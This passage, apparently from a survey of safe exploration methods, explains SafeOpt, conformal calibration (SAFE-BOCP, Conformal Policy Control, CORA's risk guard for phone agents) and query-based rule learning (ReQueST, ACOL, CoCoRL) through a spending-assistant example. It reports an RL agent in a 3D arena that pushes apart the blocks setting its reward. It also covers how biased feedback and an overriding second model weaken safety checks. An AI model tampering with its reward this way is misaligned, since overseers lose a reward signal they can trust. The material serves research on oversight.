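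Slow narrowing also weakens the guarantee that exploration will finish. SafeOpt's time limit depends on the number of rounds divided by β²γ. If β² grows in proportion to the number of rounds, that ratio never rises. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that they have not proved their algorithm finishes in finite time.

Other methods for heavy-tailed errors avoid drawing samples. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) truncates extreme scores and needs only a bound on a moment of the scores, which can be of lower order than the variance. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) also assumes a known moment bound, plus errors that average zero. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the usual kind of band to errors with somewhat heavier tails. All three aim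 for a high total score and do not require every action to be safe.

The scenario method still needs the exact norm of the margin function. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by drawing whole functions as well as errors. The method adjusts each random function to fit the observed scores, and at every action the band runs from the lowest function value to the highest. In one example with 1,000 actions, the standard calculation required 21,338 functions. A refined version, which counts how many functions touch the edge of the band, arrived at 674 after drawing 1,877. On a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, the algorithm improved the controller in 20 trials without a violation.

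The simulated functions can include jumps, which no norm bound allows. But the guarantee requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so someone must know how often overseers' rules jump and by how much. Tokmak and colleagues tested a band for a function with jumps but did not use it to choose safe actions. Their theorem gives the probability of safety for each trial, not for the whole run.

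### A score that is always too high

Suppose the overseer in the spending example adds 2 points to every score to be encouraging. The true limit is still 120 dollars, the assistant still allows for an error of 1, and its Lipschitz constant of 0.2 is still safe. The first purchase, at 20 dollars, now scores 12 instead of 10, so the assistant certifies purchases up to 75 dollars. It makes each later purchase at the highest amount it has certified, and the next two raise that amount to 102.50 and then 116.25 dollars. At 116.25 dollars the true score is 0.375, but the overseer reports 2.375, and the assistant certifies everything up to about 123 dollars. Its fifth purchase, at that amount, is forbidden, but the overseer gives it a score of about 1.7, and the certified amount keeps rising towards 130 dollars.

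The certified limit approaches 120 + 10(b − w) dollars, where b is the bias and w is half the width of the band.

| Constant bias in the scores | Certified limit, band ±1 | Certified limit, band ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 119 |
| +0.5 | 115 | 124 |
| +1 | 120 | 129 |
| +2 | 130 | 139 |

With an upward bias of half a point, the assistant is safe while its band is wide but becomes unsafe once repeated purchases narrow it. A downward bias only makes it miss permitted purchases. With a bias of −1 and a band of ±1, for example, the limit stops at 100 dollars.

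The assistant cannot detect the bias from the scores, because an overseer with a limit of 140 dollars who scored every purchase correctly would give the same scores. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant needs other information, such as a second, more careful review of some purchases.

A band can tolerate a bias if it was built to allow for one of that size. LoSBO allows for bias through its error limit E, and the scenario method does so if its simulated errors include the bias. Bogunovic and Krause's widened band also does so, since a constant bias is a special case of their fixed discrepancy ε. They also prove that such a discrepancy can force any algorithm to lose an amount proportional to ε in every round, however long it learns. None of these methods removes the bias, and all of them fail if the allowance is too small.

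### Shared mistakes and a changing standard

Averaging repeated answers about an action doesn't remove an error that recurs in every answer, even if the error differs between actions. Suppose an overseer misreads what an item is for and scores it 1 point too high. Asking again gives the same misreading plus some random variation. If the shared error and the random variation both have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 answers still has a standard deviation of 1.005. A learner that treats the answers as independent calculates it as 0.1. Asking several people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

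*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) derives a band that allows for related errors. It treats the error as a second unknown function, with its own kernel and a known limit on its norm, and calculates the lowest and highest true scores consistent with the data. This requires no assumptions about probabilities or independence. The model allows only one score per action, because an error that depends only on the action would repeat if the action were scored again. The model describes a consistent misreading well, but someone still has to supply the limit on the size of the errors.

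The overseer's standard may also change. Suppose the overseer cuts the spending limit from 120 to 100 dollars after the assistant has certified purchases up to 110. SafeOpt never reduces its lower bound on a purchase's score, so purchases between 100 and 110 dollars stay certified, however low their new scores are.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adds time to the kernel, so that older scores provide less information about an action. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, was safer than SafeOpt on artificial data and stayed safe in a case study with gas compressors. An engineer must still choose how quickly old scores lose their influence, which means assuming how fast the rule can change.

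A learner can also track changes by repeatedly testing a reference option. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) considers new medical treatments that must not be much worse than the standard one would have been for the same patient, though nobody observes that outcome. When conditions drift, the method uses the standard treatment at every other step to keep the comparison data current. In the spending example, the assistant could repeat its 20-dollar purchase, which would score 8 after the cut instead of 10. The repeat reveals the cut only because the scores of cheap items fall along with the limit. If the overseer answered only yes or no, the purchase would be approved both before and after the cut, and repeating it would not reveal the change.

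## Conformal calibration: a promised rate of violations without a model of the rule

Every guarantee so far requires knowing something before the first trial, such as the norm of the margin function, its Lipschitz constant or the distribution of the overseer's errors. *Conformal prediction* requires no such knowledge about the margin function. It measures the past errors of any prediction method, good or bad, and uses them to set a safety margin for the next prediction. The guarantee is weaker, because it limits how often the learner breaks the rule instead of ruling out violations.

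### Nine purchases and a tenth

Suppose the assistant in the spending example has a rough formula for predicting the overseer's scores. It applies the formula to nine past purchases that played no part in building it, and subtracts the overseer's actual score from each prediction. From smallest to largest, the nine errors are

−0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.1

A positive error means that the formula was too optimistic. These nine purchases are the *calibration set*. (Papers on conformal prediction call such errors "scores", but here a score is always the overseer's rating.)

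The formula predicts a score of 2.0 for a tenth purchase. If nothing distinguishes this purchase from the other nine, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. With 90% probability, the error is therefore at most 1.1 and the true score is at least 0.9. The threshold is 0, so the assistant can make the purchase. The probability that such a limit holds is its *coverage*.

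With n calibration errors and an acceptable failure probability ε, the margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting up from the smallest. This is a slightly raised quantile of the errors. With nine errors and ε = 20%, the margin is the eighth error, 0.6. With ε = 5%, the rule requires a tenth error, so nine purchases are too few for a 95% limit. A 99% limit requires at least 99 purchases.

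The formula does not have to be accurate. If it added 3 points to every prediction, every error would also rise by 3, and the lower limit would stay the same. A useless formula only makes the margin so wide that the assistant can do very little. But calibration compares predictions with the scores the overseer reports, so it cannot correct bias in those reports.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets and new purchases. About 13% of all sets of nine will, by chance, give a limit that fails for more than a fifth of new purchases. Failures may cluster in one kind of purchase. If one purchase in ten is software and the formula always overrates software, a limit that holds for 90% of purchases may fail for nearly every software purchase.

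### A learner that picks its own purchases

The ranking argument requires the ten purchases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. Independent random draws from one source are exchangeable, but a learner doesn't choose its actions at random.

Suppose the overseer would give 20 available items the same score. The assistant picks the item with the highest prediction, which is also the item it overrates most. If each error has a 10% chance of exceeding the margin, the largest of 20 independent errors exceeds it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Exploration worsens the problem, because errors on purchases between 20 and 60 dollars reveal little about the error on a purchase at 115 dollars.

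Reweighting the calibration set can correct for a known difference between the old and new cases, but the guarantee then depends on getting the weights right. In an example from Avery and colleagues, a drug trial's calibration data come from one hospital, and the new patients, who are older, attend another. Each calibration patient then counts in proportion to how common such patients are at the second hospital relative to the first.

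### Widening the band after each violation

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, first used conformal methods for safe Bayesian optimization. They do not try to restore exchangeability. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, chooses its trials as SafeOpt does but changes the width multiplier β after each one, depending on whether the trial broke the rule. It keeps a counter, which it updates as follows:

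new counter = old counter + η(v − a)

Here v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is an allowance per trial, slightly below the violation rate that the overseer tolerates. β increases with the counter. When the counter reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the learner may take only actions from the seed set.

Suppose the overseer tolerates violations in 30% of 50 trials, η is 2 and the counter starts at 0. The allowance a is then 0.276.

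| Latest event | Counter | β for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Violation | 1.45 | infinite |
| Permitted action | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| Permitted action | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Permitted action | −0.20 | 0 |

With β = 0, the learner uses the Gaussian process's prediction with no added margin. After a violation, it returns to the seed set for one trial, and then the band narrows again.

A counter of 1 or more forces a safe trial, so the counter can exceed 1 by at most the effect of one violation. Since the counter is a running total of violations minus allowances, this limits the number of violations. If the feedback is exact, the learner in the example breaks the rule at most 15 times in every run of 50. This limit holds even if the kernel is wrong or the rule has a sharp edge. The counter needs only a yes or no after each action, though the Gaussian process still needs graded scores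 to choose actions well.

The drawback is that the learner discovers a band is too narrow only by breaking the rule. Permitted trials also build up credit for later violations. After 20 permitted trials in the example, the counter is at −11, and the learner could break the rule nine times in a row before it had to return to the seed set. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every tolerated rate above zero, but the proof works only if the run is long enough to allow more than one violation. At a rate of 1%, that means more than 100 trials.

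If the scores are noisy, a forbidden action can score above the threshold and not be counted as a violation. The noisy version of the algorithm therefore counts every score below a somewhat higher level as a violation. For 25 trials, normally distributed errors and 90% reliability, that level is about 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The violation rate then stays within the tolerated limit with at least 90% probability. Setting the level requires knowing how often errors of each size occur, or having a sample of them. The method thus needs no assumption about the rule, but it still needs one about the feedback. If an overseer added 2 points to every score, violations could still go uncounted.

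Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt in 1,000 simulated runs with exact safety feedback, giving both algorithms a length scale three times too long. With a tolerated violation rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit and reached 97.5% of the best possible score by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25, and its violation rate exceeded 30% for much of the run.

When the kernel and norm bound were correct, as SafeOpt assumes, SafeOpt never broke the rule and reached about 83% of the best score in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed to break the rule in 10% of trials, reached 84.5%, so tolerating violations gained very little.

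Avery and colleagues build on this method to study new medical treatments, using conformal prediction to put an upper limit on the unobserved result of the standard treatment. This limit can also fail, and its failures count toward the tolerated rate. If the tolerated rate is 5% and the limit fails 1% of the time, about 4% remains for the optimizer. With four such limits, only about 1% remains.

### Staying close to a policy with a known record

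A counter reacts to violations after they happen, whereas *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new policy's violation rate before anyone uses it. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The method needs an old policy with an acceptable violation rate, records of what that policy did, and a new policy that has been trained to perform better but not tested for safety. It works because the learner has the exact probabilities under both policies. The learner can therefore calculate how much more often the new policy would make an expensive purchase, even without knowing how the overseer will judge one.

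The method limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one by capping each action's new probability at c times its old probability, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose 80% of the old policy's purchases are cheap, 18% medium and 2% expensive, while the new policy's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Among 1,000 recorded purchases by the old policy, the overseer objected to 10 of the 180 medium ones and 5 of the 20 expensive ones.

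| Cap c | Cheap | Medium | Expensive | Estimated violation rate | With a worst-case record added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (old policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| 25 (new policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 14.2% | 16.3% |

To estimate the rate for a given cap, the method weights each recorded purchase by how much more probable it is under that cap. With c = 1, every medium or expensive purchase counts 2.5 times. With c = 25, each expensive one counts 25 times, so the estimate depends heavily on 20 records. To be cautious, the method adds one imaginary record with the largest weight and the worst outcome. This raises the estimate for c = 1 to 4.0%, and would raise it to 4.9% if there were 200 records in the same proportions.

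If the overseer tolerates 5%, the learner can use c = 1 but not c = 5. The method tests caps from the smallest upwards, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the cap before it. Taking the largest cap with an acceptable estimate would bring back the optimizer's curse, since a large cap may pass only because its estimate is too low.

The learner can apply the cap without retraining. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with a probability that depends on the cap, and draws again after each rejection. With c = 1, it accepts all cheap purchases and 4% of expensive ones.

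Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · s

where α is the tolerated rate and s measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced by another. If α is 5% and s is 2%, the limit is 6.9%. So the theorem guarantees the tolerated rate only approximately, unless the choice of cap is very stable. It holds for a finite number of records and makes no assumption about the smoothness of the overseer's rule, but the situations the learner meets must keep coming from the same distribution. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations.

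The old policy is safe only in that its violation rate is acceptable. In the example, it had already broken the rule 15 times, and the method learns from those violations which purchases are risky. If the old policy had avoided violations by never making an expensive purchase, the cap would keep the new one from making any, just as SafeOpt cannot reach actions beyond a gap.

### Medical answers and artificial molecules

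Prinster and colleagues' paper also includes a related method, which adjusts a threshold instead of a policy. They tested it on the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, which earlier researchers had split into single claims. They deleted every claim whose confidence fell below the threshold, aiming to limit the share of false claims among those that remained.

A stricter threshold can raise the share of claims that are false. If two of ten claims are false and the filter removes four true ones, the false share rises from 20% to 33%. Standard conformal methods for choosing a threshold assume that this cannot happen. The new method kept the false share at or below the target at every level tested, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

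The biomolecular experiment did test the capped policy. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which were scored by artificial functions that imitate the structure of protein design. Some sequences were infeasible, meaning they broke the problem's rules. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The cap limited this share while the model continued to improve. When the tolerated rate was above 60%, the capped model even did slightly better than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

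An infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation, so tolerating a 60% rate of them can make sense here. The experiment shows that the method can follow a chosen rate with a language model and an enormous number of possible actions. It does not test the low rates that an overseer would want for serious mistakes.

### Blocking steps in phone apps

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to AI agents that operate phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian rates the step's risk between 0 and 1. The agent carries out steps rated below a threshold. For the rest, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

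The threshold comes from n labelled steps. It is the highest value for which

(harmful steps the agent would carry out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,075 labelled steps and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful ones. Labellers judge each step from the screen, the user's goal and the proposed action, without seeing what happens next. The agent can therefore learn about a harmful payment without making one, if the labels are right.

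Feng and colleagues write that setting α to 1% keeps harmful steps to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself. Their formula guarantees slightly less, because it divides the number of harmful steps carried out by the number of all proposed steps. If the agent proposes 1,000 steps and carries out 500, of which 10 are harmful, the formula gives a rate of 1%, but 2% of the steps the agent carried out were harmful.

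Steps within a task are also not exchangeable, since each step determines the next screen. Feng and colleagues keep whole tasks together when they split the data. This prevents near-copies from appearing in both the calibration and test sets, but it does not make the steps exchangeable.

Their results are mixed. On 150 tasks designed to provoke harmful behaviour, they tested the agent AutoGLM with and without CORA. Harmful steps that the agent carried out made up 4.37% of all steps with CORA and 3.58% without it. The agent also carried out a much larger share of steps with CORA, 79.8% against 44.4%. Feng and colleagues call this share the "goal achievement rate", but it does not measure whether the agent finished its task. Among the steps carried out, the reported harm rate was lower with CORA (5.34% against 6.42%). For several other systems, though, the reported harm rate among steps carried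 out is lower than the rate among all steps, which is impossible under their definitions. On a separate benchmark, CORA detected 76% of risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

In a test with a 5% limit, the calibrated threshold led to a harm rate of 2.42%, and the agent carried out 90% of its steps. In another test with the same threshold, the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit, and the agent carried out 93% of its steps. The higher share of steps suggests that the Diagnostician let through some that the Guardian had stopped. The calibration covers only the threshold, so it gives no guarantee once another model can override the threshold.

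### A hundred violations in ten thousand actions

SafeOpt's theorem covers the whole run, so a 1% limit means that at most one run in 100 contains any violation. A 1% limit on the violation rate, by contrast, allows about 100 violations over 10,000 actions. With exact feedback, SAFE-BOCP guarantees at most 100 in every such run. The guarantees for Conformal Policy Control and CORA limit an average, so one run may contain 300 violations if others contain few.

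Making the violation rate low enough to protect a whole run takes a great deal of data. Limiting the rate to one in a million per action is enough for a 99% chance of no violation in 10,000 actions. CORA's formula then needs at least 999,999 labelled steps, and no harmful step among them may pass the threshold.

A 1% rate may be acceptable when each violation is small and someone can undo it. If the assistant buys 100 unwanted items in 10,000 purchases and each return costs 10 dollars, the overseer can weigh the 1,000 dollars in returns against the time saved. The same rate is unacceptable for an assistant that can delete the only copy of a file or send a patient's records to an employer. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling only the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

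A rate also doesn't measure the size of a violation, so a purchase for 121 dollars counts as much as one for 10,000. A learner that maximizes its score within such a limit may choose the forbidden actions that score best, and those may be the most harmful. Conformal Policy Control can limit the average loss in dollars instead, if the largest possible loss is known, but it must then assign that loss to the imaginary worst-case record. To keep the average below 10 dollars when a single mistake could cost a million, the method needs about 100,000 records even for the old policy.

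A guaranteed violation rate is preferable to a guarantee of no violations that rests on a false assumption, because an overseer who knows the rate can at least decide whether to use the system. SafeOpt's norm bound is almost always a guess, and in Zhang and colleagues' test with the wrong kernel, nothing in the algorithm limited the violations. But knowing the rate does not make 100 irreversible mistakes acceptable. If even one would be too many and nobody can defend the stronger assumptions, the learner has to stay within its seed set or ask the overseer.

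An engineer can combine the two guarantees. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires only that the learner return to the seed set when the counter reaches 1, and it allows any band before that. The learner could therefore use SafeOpt's full band from the start and let the counter widen it further after violations. If the kernel and norm bound are right, violations remain as unlikely as SafeOpt's theorem guarantees. The counter still limits the rate of violations if either is wrong, but the learner discovers the error only after it has broken the rule.

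## Labelling behaviour nobody has carried out: ReQueST and learned driving rules

A learner that asks about an action can find out that it is forbidden without breaking the rule. In the spending example, the assistant can search for the limit by asking about amounts both above and below it.

### Eight questions about a spending limit

Suppose the overseer answers only yes or no, and the assistant knows there is a single limit between 0 and 200 dollars. The assistant describes a purchase priced in the middle of the remaining range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats.

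| Described purchase ($) | Answer | The limit lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 100 and 200 |
| 150 | no | 100 and 150 |
| 125 | no | 100 and 125 |
| 112.50 | yes | 112.50 and 125 |
| 118.75 | yes | 118.75 and 125 |
| 121.88 | no | 118.75 and 121.88 |
| 120.31 | no | 118.75 and 120.31 |
| 119.53 | yes | 119.53 and 120.31 |

Eight answers narrow the range to 200/2⁸ dollars, or 78 cents, and the assistant can now buy anything up to $119.53. SafeOpt stopped at $110 even with graded scores, and with yes-or-no verdicts it could not detect an abrupt limit before crossing it. An abrupt limit is harmless here because the assistant can ask about purchases above it without making them.

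The assistant still has to assume that the rule has only one limit. In the earlier variant, the overseer forbids purchases between 120 and 150 dollars but accepts more expensive ones. The overseer would then answer yes to 100, 150, 175 and every later question, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that it may buy anything up to about 199 dollars. It could instead start by asking about every multiple of 10 dollars, which takes 21 questions, and then search the two gaps where the answer changes, with four questions each. With these 29 questions, the assistant would find both permitted ranges, which SafeOpt could never do from a 20-dollar purchase, but it could miss a forbidden range less than 10 dollars wide.

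One wrong answer can also spoil the search. In the original example, if the overseer carelessly approves the 150-dollar purchase, the next six answers are all no, and the assistant settles on a limit of 150 dollars. None of those answers contradicts the mistake. The section on permission prompts covers how often people make such mistakes.

### Inventing behaviour to ask about

Most behaviour can't be put in order like a price range, which has an obvious middle. The learner needs a way to come up with cases worth asking about and to predict what would happen in each. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that automates both steps, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). In earlier methods, people judged what an agent had already done, so the agent had to enter an unsafe state before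 anyone could label it as unsafe, as Leike and Reddy (2019) point out in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*.

ReQueST begins with recordings of behaviour that nobody has labelled. From these it trains a *generative model* of starting states and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they form a world model, which assigns a likelihood to any sequence τ of states s and actions a:

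p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The algorithm then uses the world model to invent four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which its current reward models disagree most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes things the models wrongly consider good
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states
- behaviour as different as possible from anything already labelled.

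For each kind, ReQueST searches for the sequence τ that maximizes J(τ) + w log p(τ), where J measures how well the sequence serves that purpose and the weight w sets how realistic it must be.

A person labels every step of the invented behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks, each trained from a different random start, learn to predict these labels. The algorithm averages their predicted probabilities and converts the result into a reward. In one task, a good state is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the networks on average give a state an 80% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the agent chooses a neutral state over it.

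The person keeps labelling until they are satisfied with what the invented behaviour shows about the reward model. The agent acts in the real environment only after that, using the dynamics model to plan ahead and choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

ReQueST has no equivalent of SafeOpt's theorem, and its safety test is weaker. Disagreement between the networks determines which questions to ask, but the deployed agent uses only their average, with no extra margin for uncertainty. The agent can also accept a likely danger for a large reward. In a second task, a racing game, a good state is worth 10 and an unsafe one −1. A state with a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.1, so the agent prefers it to a state that is certainly neutral.

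### A trap the agent had never entered

Reddy and colleagues tested how well ReQueST learns about unsafe states on a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent started at the lower left, where it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test it started at the upper right and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

ReQueST learned to classify all unsafe states correctly without visiting any of them, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which used labels only for states the agent had visited in training, learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. According to Leike and Reddy, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of attempts.

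Labelling invented behaviour also exposed a mistake before deployment. The first reward models were trained on a few demonstrations that ended at the goal, and they wrongly assigned even higher reward to states further up and to the right. ReQueST therefore requested a label for the upper right corner, and the label "neutral" corrected the error. In later queries, the states rated best and worst clustered inside the goal and the trap, while the states with the most uncertain rewards clustered around their edges.

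This was an easy test. All the answers came from simulated users, which were programs with access to the true rule. The researchers also wrote the dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and let the algorithm place the agent anywhere on the map in a single step. The experiment shows that asking about unvisited places can reveal a trap, but it gives little evidence about the effect of errors in a learned world model. When the agent was tested from its training start, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse.

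The racing game did use a learned world model, which predicted images of a car on a road. Each invented drive lasted 50 steps, so a round of four drives required 200 labels. Leike and Reddy report a peak reward of nearly 1,700 for ReQueST and less than 1,000 for the comparison methods. Leaving out the drives chosen for the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, because the other drives rarely showed the car leaving the road.

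The two tasks needed opposite settings for realism. On the map, ReQueST worked only when it could generate impossible jumps, because a realistic first step from the lower left corner never reaches the trap. In the racing game, it worked best when every drive was possible according to the dynamics model. Unrestricted drives were hard for a person to understand, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real image.

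ReQueST learned its world model of the racing game from random driving, which can itself enter unsafe states. The paper argues that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the random driving needn't be repeated for each, and that recordings of careful experts could replace it. Reusing the model is a reasonable answer when the unsafe state is a car on virtual grass, but it doesn't help when even one visit to an unsafe state would be irreversible.

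### Apples, cliffs and human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the random behaviour and the simulated users with people. Their agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it had to avoid touching two red blocks because the distance between them determined its reward.

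Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring while trying to stay safe, which produced about 15,000 recordings. The algorithm trained its dynamics model on these and used it to generate short clips of behaviour that had never happened. Contractors rated the clips by drawing a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing one of three labels. They drew 500 curves for random behaviour and then 200 for behaviour with the highest or lowest predicted reward, which took ten hours in total.

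In the version with the cliff, training ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent that learns by trial and error. All of ReQueST's falls were mistakes contractors made while recording. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. After training, it ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

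Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe event and repeated the procedure, including the labelling. The deployed agent was about as safe as before. Although its world model was trained on no recordings of falls, the agent had learned to avoid the edge because contractors had marked clips in which it came too close.

When the red blocks were present, the standard agent learned to push them apart, which kept its own reward high until the episode ended. It barely collected any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because it learned from people's judgements of what it did, and moving the blocks could not change those judgements.

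In a simpler version that used good, neutral and unsafe labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple per episode. The agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the 500 random clips, so the labels contained very little information about the task.

### Errors in the imagined world

The dynamics model often produced poor pictures. Apples faded in and out as the agent moved, and long sequences could become a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model generated them in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues suspect the model's design was a bigger problem than a shortage of data.

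Contractors were told to give a clip a score of 0 if it was too blurry to judge. They also gave 0 to an ordinary view with no apples and no danger, so the reward model learned to treat a blurry scene as harmless. That makes sense for collecting apples, but an overseer who cannot tell what an assistant is proposing should refuse or ask for a better description.

In principle, a good world model would let people check the finished agent in simulation before using it. Rahtz and colleagues write that their models did not stay coherent long enough or match the real arena closely enough for this. They chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the real arena, which nobody could do if even one fall were unacceptable. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for 15 seconds of play.

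Small errors also accumulate over a plan. If a model had a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, independently of the others, it would have a 61% chance of getting all of 50 steps right and a 37% chance of getting all of 100 right. The agent in the 3D arena compared plans of 100 steps and carried out the first 50 before looking again. It also chose the plan with the highest predicted reward among 128, which favours plans whose reward the models overestimate.

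The spending assistant can make the same kind of mistake when it describes a purchase in words. Suppose it asks about a 115-dollar printer and the overseer correctly says yes, but delivery brings the total to 130 dollars, which is forbidden. If the assistant knows that extra costs never exceed 15%, it can stay safe by buying only items listed at 119.53/1.15, or about 104 dollars, or less. This requires someone to know the 15% limit, just as LoSBO requires someone to know the Lipschitz constant.

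### Asking only about options that could be best

ReQueST tries to learn about a wide range of behaviour. A learner that only has to choose one option from a list can ask about far fewer cases. Suppose the assistant has to buy the fastest printer the overseer permits, and it knows how fast each of ten models prints. Once it knows that the overseer permits the third-fastest, it only needs to ask about the two faster ones.

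Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, built an algorithm called ACOL on this idea. It describes each option by a list of numbers, its *features*. In its linear model, the overseer multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and permits the option if the total is no higher than a threshold. The learner knows how useful each option is but not the weights. It asks questions to estimate them, concentrating on options that it has not ruled out and that are more useful than the best one it has certified.

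Unlike ReQueST, ACOL has a proven guarantee that, if the linear model is correct, it finds the best permitted option with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of answers it needs is proportional to d/C², so halving C quadruples it. Here d is the number of features and C is the distance from the threshold to the option closest to it.

In a driving simulation, the options were ready-made controllers for a car, and the features recorded behaviour such as leaving the road, speeding and getting too close to other cars. ACOL needed about 100,000 simulated yes-or-no answers. A variant with a narrower confidence band, which gives up the guarantee, needed about 1,000. It still always found the right controller as long as the band was above a certain width.

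The spending example took only eight answers because every answer was correct. In the driving simulation, the chance of a yes changed gradually with the total, so answers about a controller near the threshold were almost random. A difference of 0.02 in the total changed the share of yeses by one percentage point. Telling a 51% share from a 50% share takes about 9,600 answers at 95% confidence. A real person asked the same question thousands of times would probably repeat their first answer, so the averaging this model relies on would not work.

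The learner can ask about forbidden controllers because it runs them only in simulation. Lindner and colleagues compared their method with one that, like SafeOpt, tries only options it has already certified. On most of their test problems, the SafeOpt-like method got stuck because forbidden options separated the permitted ones. On a simple problem designed to avoid this, it still needed many more trials than their method.

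### Why a limit transfers better than a penalty

Lindner and colleagues also compared two ways of using the overseer's rule. A learner can treat it as a limit that no option may exceed, or subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of violation. Suppose speeding earns 10 points and breaks the rule by 2 units, while driving legally earns 6. With a penalty of 3 points per unit, speeding is worth 4, so the car drives legally. If the next task makes speed twice as valuable, speeding earns 20 and legal driving 12. Speeding is then worth 14 after the penalty, so the car speeds, whereas a limit would exclude speeding in both tasks.

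The driving simulation showed the same problem. The researchers started with a car that had to keep a certain speed and then changed either its goal or its surroundings. When the car had to pull over to the right, the old penalty was so strong that the car did not complete the task. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car tried to drive between them to keep its speed. With a limit, the car pulled over safely in the first case and stopped before the blockage in the second. The penalty had to be retuned for each scenario, and even the smallest penalty that kept the car within the rule led to a lower reward than the limit.

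This comparison used the true rule, so it shows the advantage of a limit over a penalty but not how well a rule estimated from answers would transfer. It also suggests a weakness in ReQueST, which penalizes unsafe states by a fixed amount. If a later task offers larger rewards, the agent may accept a risk it would have avoided before.

### What lies between two safe drivers

An overseer may have no time to answer questions but plenty of recordings of people who followed the rule. *CoCoRL*, the algorithm in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, learns from such recordings without knowing each person's goal. For example, drivers turning left and right have different goals but obey the same traffic rules.

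Suppose one safe driver averages 6 minutes per trip above the speed limit and 2 minutes too close to another car, while a second safe driver averages 2 and 6. If the rule limits a weighted sum of these averages, a driver who averages 4 and 4 must also be safe, because that driver's sum is halfway between two sums within the limit. The same argument covers every mixture of any number of safe drivers, so CoCoRL can certify their whole convex hull as safe.

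CoCoRL does not certify a driver with 2 minutes of each, even though anyone would consider that driver safer than the other two. The point (2, 2) is not a mixture of (6, 2) and (2, 6), and the algorithm has no information that fewer minutes are better. Adding this information would enlarge the certified set, but it is an extra assumption about the rule.

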